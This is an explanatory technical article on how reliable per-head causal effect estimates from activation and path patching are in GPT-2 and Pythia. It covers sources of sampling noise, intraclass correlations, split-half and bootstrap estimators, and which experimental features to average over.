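# How reliable are per-head effect estimates from activation and path patching?

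## What a head's effect is and why its estimate varies

Activation patching and path patching are experimental methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. Both copy some of the network's internal state from one run into another and measure how much the output changes. Researchers often apply them to attention heads, the parallel units in each layer of a transformer (the architecture of most language models) that move information from one token position to another. Patching each head in turn gives an estimate of its causal effect on some behaviour. Researchers then rank the heads, pick out those with the largest effects, or compare the effects with other properties of the heads. The estimates come from a limited sample of prompts, so part of any difference between two heads is noise. The reliability of a set of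 estimates is the share of their variance across heads that comes from real differences between the heads.

### Patching one head on one prompt

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones, transforms it, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that every later layer takes as input. Because heads add their outputs separately, an experimenter can replace one head's contribution without replacing the others'. Researchers label a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

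The standard test case is indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit (a subnetwork responsible for one behaviour) of 26 heads. A typical prompt opens with John and Mary going to the store and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to"; the right continuation is "Mary". In the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example for the open-source interpretability library TransformerLens, the model gives "Mary" a logit (a token's raw score before conversion to a probability) of 18.09 and "John" a logit of 15.35. The logit difference is therefore 2.74, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56. This metric is useful because anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as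 a general prediction that a name comes next, cancels out.

Activation patching then takes three runs.

1. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt above and stores the activation of every head.
2. The experimenter runs a corrupted prompt, in which Mary and not John gives the milk. The model now favours "John", and the logit difference, still computed as "Mary" minus "John", turns negative.
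3. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the activation of one head, say 9.9, with its stored value from the clean run. Everything after that head recomputes as usual.

The head's effect on this pair of prompts is the change in logit difference between the second run and the third. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide this change by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery. In the TransformerLens example, the average logit difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones, so a normalised effect of 0.1 is a change of 0.71 logits. Repeating the third run for each head gives a 12-by-12 grid of effects.

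The patch can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Researchers call this noising, and the version above denoising. The two measure different things because the rest of the network carries clean information in noising and corrupted information in denoising, and later layers combine the patched head's output nonlinearly with whatever else reaches them. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared the noising and denoising rankings of heads on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The rank correlation was 0.919 when the corruption only swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it replaced them with three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it fell as low as 0.15. None of this disagreement need be sampling noise, since a larger sample would not remove it.

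### Direct and total effects

Head 8.6 is in the ninth layer, and changing its output alters the input to every later layer. Its measured effect in the experiment above may come entirely from how later heads process the altered input. Path patching separates the routes through which a head affects the model's output. It passes the change from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver, and blocks the other routes by freezing the remaining heads.

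In Wang and colleagues' procedure, the experimenter first runs the original prompt and an alternative prompt and stores the activations from both. A third run uses the original prompt but sets the sender to its value on the alternative prompt and freezes all other heads at their original values. This gives the input the receiver would get if only the sender had changed. A fourth run uses the original prompt again, inserts that input at the receiver, and recomputes everything downstream. The resulting change in logit difference is the effect along the chosen route.

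If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, the result is the head's direct effect. "Direct" means that the effect passes through no other attention head, though it can pass through the feed-forward layers between heads, because these recompute during the third run. Ordinary activation patching measures the head's total effect, which is its effect through all later routes together.

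The distinction changes which heads look important. Wang and colleagues found that patching the direct paths of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference; these "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two heads normally work against the correct answer. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 influence the answer through other heads, so the team found them only after choosing a different receiver, the query vectors that determine where the name movers attend.

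A head with a large direct effect may not have a total effect that stands out, either. Zhang and Nanda patched whole head outputs over 500 prompts and flagged every head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. With swapped names and the logit difference as the metric, they detected three of the four heads that steer the name movers but only one of the three name movers. This is plausibly partly because later heads compensate. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

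Terminology varies between papers. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses "average total effect" for the result of replacing the model's entire input, as writers on causal mediation do. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary activation patching as measuring a "direct effect". Anyone comparing effect sizes between papers has to check which paths each experiment allowed the effect to travel through.

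Some experiments remove a head's contribution instead of exchanging it between two matched prompts. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another prompt drawn at random. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suggested this was because later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, which zeroing destroys. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over prompts with the same sentence template and three unrelated names.

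### The effect as an average

One pair of prompts says little about a behaviour, so researchers average. Write $x$ for a prompt, $x'$ for the donor (the prompt or run that supplies the replacement activation), and $m$ for the output metric. For head $h$, the effect on one pair in the noising direction is

$$d_h(x,x') = m(x) - m(x;\, h \leftarrow x'),$$

where the last term is the metric after head $h$ has taken its value from the donor. The head effect is the expectation of this quantity over a population $D$ of prompt–donor pairs:

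$$\theta_h = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim D}\,[\,d_h(x,x')\,].$$

A positive value means that the head normally supports the correct answer. A head's effect is defined for a particular population of prompts and donors. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make their joint distribution an explicit part of any claim about where a behaviour is located in a network, since a component can act differently on other text. The definition also includes the metric, the direction of the patch, the token positions and the open routes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), for instance, uses the probability of the expected token as the metric and a head's mean activation over clean runs as the donor value, and averages over corrupted prompts from several datasets. This is a legitimate head effect, but there is no reason to expect it to match one defined by logit differences and single donors.

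Nobody can run the whole population. An experimenter draws $n$ pairs and computes

$$\hat{\theta}_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_h(x_i, x'_i).$$

Doing this for every head in GPT-2 small gives a vector of 144 estimates, which is the output of the experiment. Making these estimates precise takes many runs. Wang and colleagues averaged their path-patching effects over more than 200 pairs. Even plain activation patching takes 28,800 patched runs on 200 pairs, one for each head on each pair. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of components, which is why Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, studied attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation.

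### Where the variation comes from

Estimates of a head's effect vary because experimenters sample the inputs. A trained language model has fixed weights, and its logits on a fixed input are the same every time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Patching does not change this. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which patches whole layers, reports that a patching run returns exactly the unpatched probability when it replaces nothing. Repeating an experiment with the same prompts and donors therefore yields the same estimates, and that agreement is no evidence about the population of inputs.

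Prompts are the most visible source of variation. The TransformerLens example uses eight indirect-object prompts, and their unpatched logit differences run from 1.72 to 5.77. The prompt "When Dan and Sid went to the shops, Sid gave an apple to" scores 1.72, while the version in which Dan gives the apple scores 5.28. Part of such a gap reflects the model's general preference for one name over another rather than its tracking of who gave what to whom. Averaging the two versions of each sentence cancels much of this preference, and the four pair averages lie between 3.25 and 4.18. These scores are for the whole model, not individual heads, but they show how much the design of a prompt set can reduce variation without more prompts.

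The effects of single heads also vary a great deal across prompt pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit on 1,000 prompt pairs, and for 22 of them the standard deviation across pairs exceeded the absolute mean effect. If a head's standard deviation equals its absolute mean effect, the standard error is 20% of the effect with 25 independent pairs and about 3% with 1,000. The circuit heads are favourable cases, because researchers selected them for their importance to the task. For a head whose true effect is close to zero, the same absolute error can easily reverse the estimate's sign.

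The choice of donor also adds variation. Wang and colleagues built sentences from a list of 100 first names and took their donors from versions with three random names. The list allows nearly a million ordered triples, and the experiment uses one per prompt. Because the particular tokens in a donor can matter, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) includes a control donor that follows the same rule as the matched one but contains a fresh random sample of tokens.

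The choice of donor can change which components have statistically significant effects. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, patched 42 components of language models, some individual heads and others whole layers' outputs, using four different pairings of donors with prompts. The pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components. Only 14 were significant in all four, and almost all of those significant in only some pairings were individual heads. Such counts exaggerate instability somewhat, because a very small change in a component's estimate can move it across the significance threshold. Still, a researcher who had used only one pairing could not have told which heads were unstable.

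Using a mean activation as the donor removes the variation that comes from pairing each prompt with an individual donor, but some sampling error remains because the mean is computed from a finite set of prompts. Using a mean also changes the quantity being estimated, since in a nonlinear network the effect of inserting an average activation generally differs from the average effect of inserting individual ones.

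Some experiments corrupt the input with random noise instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda tested a version that adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of key tokens (the vectors that represent them at the model's input), with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. Each draw of noise produces a different corrupted run, so a head's effect varies randomly even on a single prompt. Zhang and Nanda also found that noise and name-swapping flagged different sets of heads. More draws would average out the randomness but would not resolve this difference, because the two corruptions define different effects.

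Whether phrasing is part of an effect's definition or a source of sampling variation depends on the claim being made. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish resampling variance, which appears when the prompts are a new draw from the same distribution, from rephrasing variance, which appears when the wording changes. They scored edges, the connections between components, rather than whole heads. On a subject–verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, their circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. The indirect-object dataset of Wang and colleagues has 15 templates. If the claim concerns those 15 sentence forms, filling them with more names makes the estimates more precise. If it concerns English sentences about giving in general, the experimenter has a sample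 of only 15 wordings, however many prompts they generate.

The 144 errors in a vector are not independent, because every head normally gets the same prompts and donors. A sample that happens to contain strong examples of the behaviour can therefore enlarge many effects together. An error that shifted all heads equally would preserve the differences between them, while errors that differed from head to head would scramble the ranking. Error bars computed separately for each head can't distinguish these cases, but a second sample can, because it shows whether the same heads come out high and low. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) split a text corpus into two halves and measured every head on both, using a related intervention that removes one direction from each head's output and leaves the rest in place. An experimenter could test whole-head patching the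 same way, by drawing new prompts and donors from the same population, computing the 144 effects again, and checking how much of the spread across the first vector reappears in the second.

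## The share of cross-head variance that is signal: definitions and estimators

When an experimenter estimates the effects of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on two samples of prompts and donors, some heads score high both times and others change rank. Quantifying this agreement requires a model of how the estimates vary.

### Signal variance and noise variance

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, set out such a model for numbers computed from trained networks. They separate the units, which are the things a researcher measures, from the replicates, which are repeats that differ only in something the researcher wants to average over. Here the units are heads, and a replicate is a fresh sample of prompt–donor pairs. The estimate for head $h$ from replicate $s$ is

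$$\hat{\theta}_{h,s} = \theta_h + e_{h,s},$$

where $\theta_h$ is the head effect over the whole population and $e_{h,s}$ is noise that averages to zero over replicates. Write $\tau^2$ for the variance of the true effects across heads and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise. If some heads are noisier than others, $\sigma^2$ is the average of their noise variances. The reliability of a single replicate is the signal's share of the total:

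$$\rho_1 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Averaging $K$ independent replicates leaves $\tau^2$ alone and divides the noise variance by $K$, so

$$\rho_K = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/K}.$$

Written in terms of the single-replicate reliability, this becomes the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published in separate papers in 1910:

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1 + (K-1)\rho_1}.$$

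It converts the reliability of one amount of data into the reliability of another.

A measurement with low noise can still have low reliability if the units hardly differ. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's activations into many candidate features. One benchmark, which scores automatically written descriptions of the features, varied by only about 0.5% when Chanin reran it on the same autoencoder with five random seeds. Yet Chanin could not confidently distinguish the benchmark's differences between four similar autoencoder designs from chance. Rerunning a measurement on one object estimates $\sigma^2$ but gives no information about $\tau^2$.

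### Three estimators on one example

In a hypothetical example, we split 200 prompt–donor pairs at random into two halves of 100. Each head then has one estimate from each half, $a_h$ and $b_h$, and the full-sample estimate is their average. The mean square between heads (MSB) is 0.020 and the mean square within heads (MSW) is 0.004, both in squared logits.

MSW measures how much the estimates for the same head differ between halves. With two halves, it is half the squared difference between $a_h$ and $b_h$, averaged over heads, and it estimates $\sigma^2$, the noise variance of one half. MSB is the variance of the full-sample estimates across heads, multiplied by the number of replicates $K$, and it estimates $\sigma^2 + K\tau^2$. In the example, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.004 and $\tau^2$ is about (0.020 − 0.004)/2 = 0.008.

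The intraclass correlation (ICC) works directly from the two mean squares. For the average of $K$ replicates, and for a single replicate, it is

$$\text{ICC}(1,K) = 1 - \frac{\text{MSW}}{\text{MSB}}, \qquad \text{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{\text{MSB} - \text{MSW}}{\text{MSB} + (K-1)\,\text{MSW}}.$$

This gives 1 − 0.004/0.020 = 0.80 for the full sample and 0.016/0.024 = 0.67 for one half.

The split-half method correlates $a_h$ with $b_h$ across the 144 heads. The halves share only the true effects, so their covariance is $\tau^2$, or 0.008. Each half has a variance of $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, or 0.012, so the correlation is 0.008/0.012 = 0.67. This is the reliability of an average over 100 pairs, but the experimenter will normally use the average over all 200. The Spearman–Brown formula with $K = 2$ gives the reliability of that average as (2 × 0.67)/(1 + 0.67) = 0.80.

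An experimenter who has a standard error for each head can estimate reliability without splitting the data. Across heads, the full-sample estimates have a variance of MSB/2 = 0.010 and a mean squared standard error of MSW/2 = 0.002. A fifth of the observed variance is noise, so the reliability is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.80. Halving the data doubles the mean squared standard error to 0.004 and leaves the signal variance at 0.008, so the half-sample reliability is again 0.008/0.012 = 0.67.

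The agreement follows from algebra. If each of the 200 pairs counts as a replicate, the mean squared standard error is MSW/200 and the observed variance is MSB/200, so their ratio is MSW/MSB, as in the ICC formula. Real data will produce small discrepancies, because the two halves will have slightly different variances and provide less information about the noise than 200 separate pairs do.

The standard-error method is useful for published results because it needs only a table of head effects with error bars. However, it depends on those error bars being right. If the 200 pairs come from 15 sentence templates and the claim is about sentences in general, a standard error that treats the pairs as independent will be too small, and the reliability estimate will be too high.

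*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) combines the same quantities differently, for an intervention that randomly replaces pixels in heart-ultrasound recordings. It takes two independent batches of three random replacements per case and divides the covariance of the batch means by the variance of their average. In the example here that is 0.008/0.010, or 0.80 again. This version does not require the two batches to be equally noisy.

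Some fields report the square root of reliability instead, so 0.80 becomes 0.89. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) compares the split-half and standard-error methods on brain recordings, where this square root estimates the highest correlation that any model could reach with the averaged response. The split-half version it describes also averages over many random splits, so the estimate doesn't depend on one particular split.

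An experimenter can also use the Spearman–Brown formula to work out how much data to collect. For human ratings of word meaning, *SCRIBE* (2026) estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when people judge the items out of context, and 25 to 29 when they judge them in context. In the patching example, where 200 pairs give a reliability of 0.80, reaching 0.90 would take 450 pairs and 0.95 would take 950. The formula also gives a reliability of about 0.02 for a single pair, so a grid of head effects from one pair of prompts would be almost entirely noise.

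All of these figures depend on the set of heads as well as the set of prompts. With a noise variance of 0.002, a subset of heads whose true effects have a variance of 0.001 rather than 0.008 would have a reliability of only 0.33. This matters in practice because a few heads with large effects can account for most of $\tau^2$.

### When every head gets the same prompts

The one-way ICC used above treats a head's two estimates as interchangeable and ignores which half each came from. But in a patching experiment the first half normally consists of the same 100 pairs for all 144 heads. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Generalizability theory, a framework that divides the variance of a measurement by source, writes the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$ as

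$$d_{h,i} = \mu + \alpha_h + \beta_i + \gamma_{h,i}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_h$ is the head's lasting deviation from it, and $\beta_i$ is the amount by which pair $i$ shifts every head's effect. The remainder, $\gamma_{h,i}$, is the head-by-prompt interaction, the part of the effect specific to this head on this pair. In most fields this last term also contains random measurement error, because testing the same person twice on the same question can give different results. Patching a fixed network returns the same value each time, so here the term contains only interaction.

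If a pair raises every head's effect by 0.05 logits, the gap between heads 9.9 and 8.6 stays the same, and so does the whole ranking. If it raises 9.9 by 0.05 and lowers 8.6 by 0.05, the gap changes by 0.1. For comparisons between heads, only the interaction is noise. With $n$ pairs the relevant reliability is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2/n},$$

where $\tau^2$ is now the variance of $\alpha_h$. The two-way ICC for consistency, written ICC(C,1) for one replicate, estimates this quantity by removing each replicate's average across heads before it computes the noise. The one-way ICC leaves the common shift in and counts it as noise.

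The table gives the reliability of one half in the example, first without changes and then after two changes to the second half. In the multiplied case, the average effect across heads is assumed to be zero.

| Second half of the data | One-way ICC | Two-way ICC | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Every effect raised by 0.1 logits | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Every effect multiplied by 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

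Liu, Hong and Tong (2026) object in *Beyond Point Estimates* that the Pearson correlation can equal 1.0 when one set of measurements is a shifted or rescaled copy of the other, so it may overstate test-retest reliability. This matters for claims about the size of an effect, such as that head 9.9 contributes 0.7 logits, but much less for claims about which heads have larger effects than others, because shifting every head's estimate by the same amount doesn't change their order.

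In patching data, stretching is probably more common than shifting. Most heads have effects near zero, and a sample of prompts on which the model relies heavily on a circuit will enlarge the big effects and leave the small ones about the same. The additive model counts this as interaction, although stretching does not reorder the heads. A two-way ICC somewhat below the Pearson correlation is a sign of stretching.

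Ordinary standard errors also include the common shift. To make the standard-error method match the two-way ICC, the experimenter subtracts the mean of the 144 effects on each pair from each of those effects before computing the standard errors. Li and Ni use the two-way form to report how reliable a score is. They keep the one-way form for correcting correlations for noise, because the exact distribution behind their method holds only for that form.

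### Effect sizes and ranks

Some researchers correlate the ranks of the heads across halves (the Spearman correlation) instead of the effects themselves (the Pearson correlation). The two can differ greatly. Suppose 10 of the 144 heads have a true effect of 1 logit, the other 134 have none, and each half adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Pearson correlation between halves is 0.87, because the 10 heads are clearly separated from the rest in both halves. The Spearman correlation is only about 0.19, because the 134 inactive heads make up most of the ranking and their order is random in each half. Such data are excellent for finding the important heads but almost useless for ordering all the heads.

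The same case shows why the Spearman–Brown formula is unsafe for rank correlations. Doubling the data raises the Pearson correlation to 0.93, exactly as the formula predicts. The formula also predicts that the Spearman correlation would rise from 0.19 to 0.32, but it would not rise, because more data cannot rank heads whose true effects do not differ.

Basavaraj and Kumar remove one direction from a head's output and report Spearman correlations between halves of their documents, without adjusting them to the full sample size. Their value for GPT-2 is 0.795 with 64 documents in each half. The Spearman–Brown formula would raise that to 0.89 for all 128 documents, but this is only a rough guide. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.974 between two sets of prompts for zero ablation of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. A value that high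 is possible only if most of the small effects repeat, not just the large ones.

### How precisely the data fix the reliability

An estimate of reliability has sampling error of its own. If the true effects and the noise are both Gaussian, and the noise has the same variance for every head, then

$$\frac{1 - \hat{\rho}_K}{1 - \rho_K} \sim F_{N(K-1),\,N-1}$$

for $N$ heads and $K$ replicates, where $\hat{\rho}_K$ is the one-way ICC. The example has 144 and 143 degrees of freedom, and the middle 95% of that F distribution runs from about 0.72 to 1.39. Dividing 0.20, the estimated noise share, by these two values gives a noise share between 0.14 and 0.28, and hence a reliability between about 0.72 and 0.86. The corresponding interval for one half is 0.57 to 0.75. Liu and colleagues give an approximate formula that needs only the ICC, the number of units and the number of replicates, and it yields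 the same limits.

With only the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit, the same estimate of 0.80 would have an interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.91. For 144 heads, treating the 200 pairs as separate replicates rather than as two halves narrows the interval slightly, to about 0.75 to 0.84. Reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75 from two different 144-head models are therefore hard to tell apart. Researchers in other fields often overlook this uncertainty. Liu and colleagues rechecked the conclusions that eleven neuroimaging articles drew from ICCs and found clearly valid inferences in only two.

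If the heads do not differ at all, MSW exceeds MSB about half the time, which makes the ICC negative. With 144 heads and two halves, the full-sample estimate must exceed about 0.24 for a one-sided test at the 5% level to rule out zero. Maier and colleagues show that reporting negative values as zero biases estimates upwards when the signal is weak, because it removes the low errors and keeps the high ones.

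The F interval is probably too narrow for patching data. Head effects are strongly skewed, with most near zero and a few far from it, so MSB depends heavily on a handful of heads. The interval is too wide in one respect, because it allows for uncertainty about which heads were sampled, whereas GPT-2 small's 144 heads are not a sample from a larger population. But errors in the few heads with large effects still carry great weight, and large effects may well be noisier than small ones. In simulations where noise grew strongly with the score, Li and Ni found that nominal 90% upper confidence bounds held in only 79% to 84% of runs.

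Correlated errors are a more serious problem. The noise estimate has 144 degrees of freedom only if the heads' errors are independent. But the heads share their prompts, and later heads respond to earlier ones, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the errors followed about ten independent patterns, MSW would have only about ten effective degrees of freedom, and the interval would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The jackknife is a safer method. It divides the prompts into batches, recomputes the reliability with each batch left out in turn, and bases the interval on how much the result varies. This keeps together all the errors that a prompt causes across heads. Leaving out heads one at a time is also worthwhile, because it shows whether the reliability estimate depends heavily on two or three of them.

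### Replicates that share their errors

Only noise that changes between replicates enters MSW. The effects of anything the experimenter holds fixed count as signal, which can make poor data look reliable.

Rerunning the experiment on identical inputs returns the same 144 numbers, so MSW is zero and the reliability is 1, even if $\sigma^2$ is a hundred times $\tau^2$. Li and Ni face the same problem with benchmarks, where a model gives identical answers each time it gets the same prompt, so they use different instruction wordings and answer orders as replicates.

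Partial versions of this mistake are harder to notice. Suppose that, of the noise variance of 0.002 in the full-sample estimates, 0.0015 comes from the choice of prompts and 0.0005 from the choice of donors. An experimenter who draws new donors but keeps the prompts will find a correlation of (0.008 + 0.0015)/0.010, or 0.95, between the two sets of estimates, instead of the correct 0.80. A similar error can occur with mean ablation if both halves use the same average activation from a single reference set, because any error in that average affects both halves and is counted as signal.

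The correlation between halves can also be too low. This happens when a random split puts the two prompts of a name-swapped pair, like those in the TransformerLens example, in different halves. The model's preference for one name then gives the halves opposite errors. Keeping each pair in the same half prevents this.

A subtler error is to estimate reliability by correlating the head effects computed on two bootstrap resamples. The bootstrap simulates fresh sampling by drawing $n$ prompt–donor pairs, with replacement, from the original $n$ pairs. The effects computed on both resamples therefore scatter around the original estimates, not the true effects. Bootstrapping is reasonable for measuring how much a circuit changes across resamples, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) do in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* by building 100 such datasets and rerunning a circuit-finding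 method on each.

To see how much this matters, write $v$ for the noise variance of the original full-sample estimates. Each resample contains the true effects, the original sample's error, with variance $v$, and new resampling noise, whose variance is also about $v$. The first two parts are common to both resamples, so their correlation is

$$r_{\text{boot}} \approx \frac{\tau^2 + v}{\tau^2 + 2v} = \frac{1}{2 - \rho},$$

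where $\rho$ is the true reliability of the full sample. With no signal at all, $\tau^2$ is zero and the correlation is still 0.5. Someone who then applied the Spearman–Brown formula would report 0.67 for pure noise. The distortion shrinks as reliability rises: a true value of 0.50 gives 0.67, and the 0.80 of the example gives 0.83. Solving for $\rho$ gives $2 - 1/r_{\text{boot}}$, which recovers an approximate reliability from a bootstrap correlation that somebody has already published.

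Disjoint halves avoid the problem. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) argues that in online experiments on customers, two halves with no customer in common have independent sampling errors, so the covariance between their effect estimates is an estimate of the covariance of the true effects, with no noise term to subtract. However, each half is smaller and therefore noisier. The bootstrap is still useful for the standard-error method, because the standard deviation of a head's effect across many resamples is a standard error that an experimenter can use directly.

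A correctly estimated reliability does not show whether the experiment measured the right thing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes a natural programming mistake, in which a researcher tries to switch off one head by zeroing part of the attention layer's output. The layer has already mixed all its heads together by then, so zeroing part of the output does not isolate any of them. The resulting 144 estimates could still agree closely from one sample of prompts to the next.

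### What to average over and what to report separately

To use any of the estimators above, researchers must decide which features of the experiment may vary between replicates. Li and Ni offer a rule. A feature is a replicate if its setting is not named in the reported result and its settings are exchangeable, meaning any one could replace another. It is a protocol if its setting is named, as in "two-shot accuracy", the score a model gets after seeing two solved examples. Researchers average over replicates and report each protocol separately. They should classify the features before the analysis and treat doubtful cases as protocols. Generalizability theory makes the same distinction between random and fixed facets.

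The advice about doubtful cases rests on comparing the harm from averaging settings that disagree with the harm from separating settings that agree. Averaging can hide a reversal. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the language model Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points with no solved examples in the prompt and led by 16.6 points with two, but the average over both settings shows only a 6.4-point lead for Qwen2-1.5B. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them. Separating settings that agree only reduces statistical power somewhat. In simulations with stable rankings, the separate analysis reached the right verdict for 89.5% of model pairs, against almost 100% for the pooled one.

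A low ICC across protocols may partly reflect real differences between the protocols, unlike a low ICC across replicates. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored how well language models could describe the features of sparse autoencoders. One of their scores had an ICC of 0.028 across four text collections in Pythia-160M. A feature that scores differently on Wikipedia and on computer code may be specific to one kind of text, so real differences could partly explain the low ICC. But when they drew new examples at random from a single collection, the ICC was −0.021, with an interval that included zero, which differences between kinds of text cannot explain.

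Applied to head effects, the rule sorts the main features of a patching experiment as follows.

**Prompt wording.** The names, places and objects that fill the slots of a sentence are replicates, because no one reports an effect for particular names such as John and Mary. If the claim is about indirect-object sentences in general, templates are replicates too, and a split must keep all prompts from one template in the same half. Templates known to engage different parts of the network, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher found for subject–verb agreement, are not exchangeable, and each group of templates needs its own estimate. Méloux and colleagues likewise test resampled prompts, newly generated datasets and paraphrases as separate sources of variation.

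**Donor.** Individual donors are replicates if they all come from one stated distribution. In Mazaheri's experiment with four donor pairings, ten heads in one layer had effects of about 0.001 to 0.005 in size and were significant in only some pairings. Patching the whole residual stream at that layer had effects of 0.035 to 0.051 and was significant in every pairing. Variation between donors was thus large compared with the smallest effects but did not affect the significance of the largest, as expected from ordinary noise. The kind of donor is a protocol, because an average activation, a sentence with the names swapped and a sentence with unrelated names each define a different effect.

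**Corruption type.** This is part of the protocol, because experimenters have to report whether they swapped names or added random noise to the embeddings. Averaging results from the two methods would give a head effect that doesn't correspond to any experiment someone would run. The direction of the patch (noising or denoising) and the strength of any random noise are also part of the protocol, but each random draw is a replicate.

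**Metric.** Switching between logit difference, probability and accuracy can change the result a great deal. Mazaheri scored how visible a concept was at each layer of a language model, once by the concept's percentile rank in the vocabulary and once by the logarithm of its rank. The two scores peaked about fifteen layers apart, and their profiles across layers correlated at only 0.58. These profiles compare layers, but rankings of heads can also change with the metric. Some metrics may not distinguish the heads at all. GPT-2 small gets 0.0% on the arithmetic task in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, so removing a head cannot lower its accuracy. If no removal raises it either, every effect is zero, $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ are both zero, and the reliability is undefined.

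## What repeated exact interventions show

An exact intervention runs the model with the changed activation in place instead of estimating the result from gradients. Several teams have repeated exact interventions on attention heads, but they varied different things between repeats (documents, prompts, donors, or the random seed of an optimisation) and changed the heads in different ways. A limited literature search in December 2026 found no split-half correlation or variance ratio for whole-head activation patching or path patching. The nearest thing to a published reliability value is for a smaller edit that removes one direction from a head's output.

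### New documents: removing one direction from each head

Value vectors are the vectors that a head averages across positions. Basavaraj and Kumar remove the part of the head's output that points along the current position's own value vector:

$$z_i = y_i - (y_i \cdot \hat{v}_i)\,\hat{v}_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the head's output at position $i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ is the value vector at that position, scaled to unit length. They edit one head at a time and leave the first token alone. The edit is milder than ablation, but it isn't trivial. In GPT-2 the average cosine between a head's output and its own value vector is 0.48, so the removed part holds on average at least 23% of the output's squared length.

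The effect of the edit is the change in language-modelling loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of ordinary text. Basavaraj and Kumar measured this effect for every head on each half of their documents, using 128 tokens per document, and correlated the heads' ranks across the two halves. To check that they had indexed the heads correctly, they first rebuilt the attention output from the stored attention patterns and value vectors. The relative error was about 0.0016, compared with more than 1.3 when the heads were in the wrong order.

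They tested GPT-2 and four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. The last two columns below give the results of applying the Spearman–Brown formula to their values, first with the number of documents each model received and then with 128 documents for every model.

| Model | Heads | Documents per half | Split-half rank correlation | Full-sample estimate | Estimate for 128 documents |
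|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 64 | 0.795 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 64 | 0.419 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 64 | 0.531 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 32 | 0.666 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 32 | 0.632 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The estimates are only a rough guide, because these are rank correlations. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) gives the same warning about its reliability estimates for rankings of survey questions. That study used 1,000 random splits of its respondents, whereas Basavaraj and Kumar describe a single split into halves.

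The difference between GPT-2 and Pythia-160M in the table is probably not an accident of sampling. If the heads are treated as independent, the approximate 95% range is 0.72 to 0.85 for GPT-2 and 0.27 to 0.55 for Pythia-160M. Correlated errors between heads make these ranges too narrow, but the gap is large, and the two models have the same number of heads and were given the same number of documents. The range for Pythia-410M, 0.45 to 0.60, overlaps with that for Pythia-160M.

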